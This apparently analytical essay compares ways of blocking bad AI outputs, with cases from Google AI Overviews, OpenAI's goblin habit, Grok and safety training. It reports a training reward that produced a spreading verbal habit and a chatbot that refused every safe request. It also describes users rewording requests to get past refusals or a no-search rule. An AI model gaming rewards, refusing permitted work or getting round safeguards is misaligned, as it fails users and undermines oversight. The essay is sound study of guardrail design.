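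Google had objected that the request was too vague because it didn't name the search terms. The court replied that the claims, together with copies of the overviews, defined the ban precisely enough, so the exact query was unnecessary. The wording of the claims is a separate question. German courts generally apply such injunctions to statements with the same core meaning as well as to identical ones, and otherwise a company could escape by changing a word. The likely scope is as follows:

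| Later AI Overview | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|
| Same claim, same query | Yes |
| Same claim, reworded query | Yes |
| Same claim in slightly different words | Probably |
| A new false claim about the publisher, such as that it is bankrupt | No |
| The same claim about another company | No |

The order therefore deals with repeats of the same claims much better than a per-query filter does, but it doesn't cover new false claims that replace them. If Google stopped the listed claims and its system produced a different falsehood about the publisher, the publisher would have to complain again. The order also refers specifically to AI Overviews, so a dispute about the same claims in AI Mode might need another decision.

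To comply, Google could withhold overviews for every search that names the publisher, which would be simple but would also remove accurate summaries of the publisher's books. It could instead check finished overviews for the forbidden claims. This would keep more overviews, but it would only work if Google could recognise each claim when it was reworded.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction and may not last. Google told The Decoder on 11 June that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final", and that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. A few days later, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal.

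Other German courts have faced similar questions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a Frankfurt case from September 2025 in which surgeons complained about an overview of a medical procedure. The court dismissed the case because the overview was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for incorrect ones. Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in a trademark and unfair competition dispute over AI-generated content about imitation perfumes. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the law firm Grünecker, presents the Munich and Berlin decisions as part of an emerging debate about how far providers are responsible for what their systems write.

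## Rules that apply to the whole system

The Munich order covers every search that could bring up one of the forbidden claims, but it covers only those claims. So a block can apply to many queries yet forbid only specific outputs. A comparison of two blocks should include which queries each one covers and whether it targets single items, a class of items or the cause of the behaviour.

The number of queries a rule covers mostly affects whether the same output recurs, because a filter on one query doesn't catch rewordings of it. The outputs the rule forbids mostly affect whether the model can substitute another bad one. If an operator forbids the word "goblin" everywhere, rewording the question won't bring it back, but the model can still write "gremlin". Forbidding all imaginary creatures prevents that substitution but also spoils answers about folklore. Removing the cause requires no list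 of forbidden outputs, provided the operator has found the cause and there is only one.

| Measure | Queries it reaches | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Per-query filter | Listed queries and close variants | Single queries |
| Google's rule against overviews for nonsensical questions | All queries that a detector recognises as nonsensical | A class of queries |
| Google's limits on satire | All queries that would retrieve satirical pages | A class of sources |
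| OpenAI's instruction against goblins | All requests made through Codex | Six creatures, then all others |
| Changing the reward that encouraged goblins | All requests to later models | A cause |
| Training from written rules | All requests to later models | Classes of answer |

### Google's rules on queries and sources

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, described Google's May 2024 changes in a company post about the glue and rocks answers. She wrote that Google doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but works on updates for broad sets of queries, including ones it hasn't seen yet. Google had made more than a dozen technical changes by then, and it still removed individual overviews.

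The question about eating rocks shows why Google needed rules on queries as well as on sources. Reid called it a "data void", a topic on which the web has few good pages. One of the only pages on the question was satire, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. A list of satirical websites would have missed that copy, so to exclude it the system has to recognise the text itself as satire.

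If the system recognises a bad source but still has to write an overview, it must use whatever ranks next. In a data void, that may be a forum joke or a page about something else. Autocomplete has the same problem, because deleting one suggestion moves another up. Google's new detector for nonsensical questions avoids it, because the system writes no overview when the detector flags a question. Limiting sources works best when good pages remain, but otherwise it is safer to limit which queries get an overview.

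A rule that covers a class of content can also miss similar content outside that class. The glue advice that came back in June 2024 cited a news article by a journalist who had eaten a glue pizza. That article was neither satire nor a forum post, so the new limits on satire and user-generated content did not obviously apply to it.

Google aims to show no overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly. For health, it announced only "additional triggering refinements", meaning tighter conditions for showing an overview, and did not publish the conditions. These evidently allowed overviews for many health searches, since overviews on liver tests were still causing problems in January 2026.

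A rule that blocks answers to a class of queries also blocks many good answers when the class is rare and the detector makes mistakes. Suppose one search in 1,000 is nonsensical, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary searches. In a million searches, the system withholds 900 overviews for nonsensical questions and 9,990 for ordinary ones. About eleven people lose a useful summary for each one spared a silly answer. Those eleven still get the ordinary links, so the loss is small and a company may reasonably accept it. The same error rate would be harder to accept in a chatbot that refuses to answer.

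### How far overviews became rarer

The best-known figures on over-blocking by Google come from BrightEdge, a company that sells search-marketing software. Goodwin's *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* reports that BrightEdge found AI answers on up to 84% of the queries it tracked during the beta, and on fewer than 15% after the public launch. People often connected this drop with the embarrassing answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) covered both together, though it noted that the 84% figure came from the beta.

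The timing doesn't fit well. In BrightEdge's own account, published by the Marketing AI Institute, the share of results with AI answers fell from 75% to 35% in mid-April, a month before the launch. On 19 May, 9to5Google (2024) already wrote that overviews seemed less common than before. Google didn't describe its changes until the last days of May.

The two groups of users also differ. People in the beta had signed up to try AI answers, and Google had reason to show them as many as possible. After the launch, everyone in the United States could get AI answers, including people who only wanted a restaurant's opening hours.

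The figures by industry also suggest that Google did not cut overviews mainly to avoid dangerous answers, since health would then have lost the most. Goodwin reports that between January and May the rate of overviews fell from 76% to 63% for health, from 36% to under 1% for restaurants, and from 30% to under 1% for travel. BrightEdge found that local queries were the least likely to get an overview and that questions were more likely to. For many local searches, a map or a list of opening hours already answers the question.

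Overviews became even rarer after Google's changes. Search Engine Land, again using BrightEdge's data, reported a fall from 11% to 7% of queries in June. The share fell from 26% to 13% for education, from 26% to 9% for e-commerce and from 14% to nearly zero for entertainment. The new restrictions may have contributed. The Keyword's *Google AI Overviews drop to new lows, citing Quora and Reddit less* also describes fewer citations of the two discussion sites, which the limit on user-generated content should produce. But fewer overviews also means fewer citations of every source, so a count of citations can't separate the two effects.

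These figures don't measure over-blocking directly, because BrightEdge counted how often overviews appeared without assessing their quality. Some of the overviews that disappeared might have been wrong. To measure over-blocking, Google would have to generate the withheld overviews privately, have people grade them, and count the good ones.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's attempts to stop its models from mentioning goblins are the best-documented case of a company trying several kinds of block on one output. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't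 find this especially alarming.

With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and this time their frequency varied with the personality the user had chosen in ChatGPT. One personality, called "Nerdy", had instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all the goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other.

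The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that mentioned neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, it tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet goblins also spread to answers without them. During training, the rate of goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop caused the spread. Playful answers that happen to contain a goblin earn a higher reward, so the model writes more of them. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns the habit, whichever personality the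 user has chosen. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Removing the personality, the reward and the examples

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its users then got answers like everyone else's, this alone should have cut mentions of goblins by about two thirds, and OpenAI's graph shows a drop for GPT-5.4 at that point. But the habit also appeared outside that personality, though less often. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that option.

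The other two measures dealt with the training itself. The company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. It needed both because the model would still learn "goblin" from old examples after the reward was gone. If developers filtered the examples but kept the reward, the model could start writing "goblin" again, much as Beigi and colleagues' coding model returned to cheating when the flawed reward came back.

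Removing the reward also works against substitutes, because it takes away the advantage of every creature the reward favoured, including ones nobody had noticed. The data filter removes only what its designers thought of, like a ban list applied to the training data. It can also remove too much, so it was important that someone checked the examples mentioning frogs.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried the model in Codex, and the company had to use an instruction instead.

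### The instruction in Codex

On 28 April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison copied the instruction from Codex's published files onto his blog. The instruction forbids the model to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that it appears twice. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that the full instructions are more than 3,500 words long.

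The wording is better than a plain list in two ways. It follows the six named creatures with a general class, so the model can't comply by switching to hamsters. It also makes an exception for relevance, which a ban list in the decoder can't express, so someone writing software for a pigeon race can still get help.

The model also had a harmless replacement for "goblin". In examples users posted, GPT-5.5 often wrote "goblin" or "gremlin" where a programmer would write "bug", and Gizmodo's reporter thought it was using the word like "thingy". If the instruction lowers the probability of "goblin" in such a sentence, most of the lost probability should go to an ordinary word. Forbidding "California" was a much harder case because the model had no other correct answer.

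Because the instruction is part of a prompt, it can make the creatures more likely in some cases by naming them, as in the experiments on ironic rebound. It also applies only where Codex supplies the prompt. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, people first noticed the habit when they used the model through OpenClaw, a separate program for running AI agents. One user wrote that the model couldn't stop calling bugs gremlins and goblins. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs in which an OpenClaw agent used "goblin" several times in a day. These agents presumably never received the Codex instruction. If so, the instruction doesn't block goblins in OpenClaw, and they would be recurrence for anyone who thought it had dealt with them.

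OpenAI's account gives no figures for how well the instruction works. Anyone can test this by using the command that removes both copies of it. A useful test would cover the whole vocabulary, in case the model starts overusing a different word. The same prompt already bans another habit, sentences of the form "I will do X, not Y". Nothing published shows that one habit led to the other.

The Indian Express observes that the instruction also drew more attention to the goblins. As with the glue pizza, the publicity gave more people a reason to look.

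### New habits after the fix

If OpenAI's changes to training had caused substitution, later models might have picked up another verbal habit. One candidate, swearing, appeared in August 2026. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, Graham Barlow says ChatGPT used the f-word for emphasis in a conversation about a television series, before he had used it himself. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit discussions about it.

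This is weak evidence of a new habit and no evidence of substitution. Barlow had written "God damn" earlier in the conversation, so the model may have been matching his tone. Nobody in the article counted how often ChatGPT swears now or how often it swore in the spring. Even if a count showed an increase, linking it to the goblin fix would require comparing a model with and without the fix, which OpenAI could do on a small model.

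### When an instruction causes the problem

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had worse experiences with editing prompts. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, guesses that the company had changed the prompt to make Grok "less woke". xAI's own explanation blamed instructions that included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

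If Willison's guess about the purpose is right, this was a serious case of substitution, because xAI's instruction was meant to reduce one kind of answer and made a far more harmful kind more likely. But the prompt may not be the whole explanation. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who objects that small changes to a prompt don't make other companies' models produce racist answers. On that view, the instruction exposed a weakness that came from training.

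The episode then caused another bad answer. Grok 4, released that week, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral jokes about MechaHitler. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI then instructed Grok to reach its own conclusions and, for questions about its identity, to distrust outside sources and avoid searching.

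These instructions cover a class of queries and a class of sources, so they apply to much more than the word "surname". Even so, xAI later had to add "even when asked" to the instruction about searching, presumably because users could get round it by telling Grok to search.

### Rewards based on written rules

Developers can also apply written rules during training by scoring answers on whether they comply. The rules can then penalise likely replacements as well as the original bad answer.

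Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed this approach at OpenAI after an earlier attempt went wrong. They had asked people to rate answers to safe and unsafe requests, trained a reward model on the ratings, and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting chatbot produced no unsafe content, but it also refused every safe request in the test.

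The ratings for safe requests included too few refusals with low scores. Only a third of these requests had any, so highly rated refusals outnumbered poorly rated ones three to one overall. The reward model therefore scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it helpfully. Although safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data, the chatbot learned to refuse everything. This was both substitution and over-blocking, because the training replaced unsafe answers with useless ones and also removed most of the good answers. The team fixed the data by adding poorly rated refusals to every safe request.

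Rule-based rewards start from simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" or "does not follow logically from the conversation". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Other rules specify which combinations of these statements are desirable for each kind of request. If someone asks for criminal advice, the ideal answer apologises briefly and declines. If someone talks about self-harm, the answer should also acknowledge the person's emotional state. If the request is safe, any refusal counts as a fault.

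The reward for an answer adds these estimates to the usual score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

Each φ is an estimate for one statement or combination of statements, and each *w* is its weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write one ideal answer, two flawed answers and one unacceptable answer to each of about 6,700 requests. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers in the right order, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. People labeled only 518 answers, to check that the estimates were accurate.

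For a dangerous request, the flawed answers are those a model might give when it can't comply, such as lecturing the user or changing the subject to ask whether they like pizza. If the reward penalised only dangerous content, these answers would score no lower than a polite refusal. Here they rank below the polite refusal and above the dangerous answer.

The team compared three versions of a large model on 283 safe requests and 70 that the model should refuse. Researchers judged the answers without knowing which version had produced each one.

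| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings (after the repair) | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of the needless refusals but was less safe than the one trained on human ratings. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. By the team's own automatic measure, 4.0% of the rule-based model's answers were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings and 30.7% for the one trained only for helpfulness.

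Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one score. The rule-based model gets 97.1, the model trained only for helpfulness gets 95.8, and the model trained on human ratings, which never gave an unsafe answer, gets 91.7. A score that ranks the models in this order gives needless refusals about as much weight as dangerous answers. An operator who thinks dangerous answers are much worse might prefer the model trained on human ratings.

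The method also depends on the judging model. The largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. With a small judge, the chatbot mainly learned to refuse, and it refused fewer safe requests as the judge became larger. So a poorly enforced rule can bring over-blocking back. Mu and colleagues add that the approach suits behaviour that people can break down into simple statements, and would be harder to apply to the quality of an essay.

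### From refusals to safe answers

Rule-based rewards still sorted requests into those to answer and those to refuse, so a dangerous output that had been blocked could recur if the request was reworded to look harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two questions that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 refused the blunter question and answered the other in full because it read like an engineering problem.

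The method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer rather than the user's likely intent. The test in the written policy is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may broadly describe how car thieves work but may not give detailed instructions. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even the broad description.

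Training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A good alternative can earn a high helpfulness score even if it doesn't do what the user asked. The table gives invented scores for four answers to a risky question.

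| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores prevents a very helpful answer from making up for a severe violation. It also discourages bare refusals. The model therefore replaces the blocked answer with something the developers have chosen to reward, which is the method's main strength.

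The last row shows a possible weakness. An answer that goes slightly too far may score highest if the violation makes it much more helpful. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the penalty grows with the harm instead of depending on a fixed line. The outcome depends on how steeply the safety score falls. If the last answer's safety score were 0.6, its reward would be 0.54 and the refusal with alternatives would score highest.

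Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use questions, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. The two models were about equally safe overall on plainly harmless and plainly malicious prompts, but the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illegal activity. The team thinks these extra failures were probably mild, since the model's unsafe answers were less severe in general. A reward that sometimes favours slightly too much detail would explain this pattern, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

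Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The gains on harmless and dual-use questions were small, but they suggest that the model didn't become safer by refusing more.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy gave a more independent check by comparing pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. Answers with the worst safety rating were a third less common after safe-completion training.

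In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues used 620 questions related to biological weapons. The two matched models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This second comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

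*ALTSTEER* (2026), a later academic paper, has the same aim. It tries to preserve the model's decisions about when to refuse while adding explanations and constructive alternatives to its responses. The paper contrasts this with SafeSteer, an earlier method that changes the model's internal activity during writing to move the answer towards safe content for each category of risk. Keeping the refusal may make the model less likely to reveal slightly too much, but the old problem of deciding which requests to refuse would remain.

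### Using a filter while waiting for a rule

The table compares these measures with a per-query filter. The times are rough, and they assume that the operator already knows what to change.

| Measure | What fills the gap | How it limits substitution | How it usually fails | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query filter | Ordinary search results | The system writes no new answer | Reworded queries get through | Hours |
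| Rule on a class of queries | Ordinary search results | The system writes no new answer | It withholds good answers and misses unusual cases | Days or weeks |
| Rule on a class of sources | An answer from the remaining pages | It excludes similar bad pages too | Few good pages may remain | Days or weeks |
| List in the prompt | The model's next choice of words | General wording can cover similar items | The model disobeys, or another product lacks the prompt | Hours |
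| Removal of a cause | What the model learns without it | Related items lose their advantage too | Another cause remains, such as old training examples | Usually the next model |
| Training from written rules | An answer that the rules favour | The rules also penalise likely replacements | The model refuses too much or reveals slightly too much | The next round of training |

The slower measures usually deal with more of the problem, but people keep using the system in the meantime. OpenAI first counted how often its models mentioned goblins in November 2025, and found the training reward responsible only after releasing GPT-5.4. In April 2026 it released another model with the same habit. Five months was a tolerable delay for goblins but would be far too long for a dangerous medical answer, so a filter that withholds the answer today is worth having even if it misses most rewordings.

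A filter alone is not enough, because it leaves the source of the bad answer in place. Developers can test a broader fix on the blocked queries and on rewordings they didn't use in designing it. They have to run these tests with the filter off, because the filter would otherwise hide any bad answer to a listed query, whether or not the fix works.

Once the broader fix passes its tests, the operator can remove the filter from a small share of traffic and check the answers. For high-risk queries, people can review the answers before any user sees them. If the answers are good, users regain a summary that the filter would have kept blocking. If the bad answer returns, the operator can restore the filter within hours and look for the part of the cause that the rule missed.
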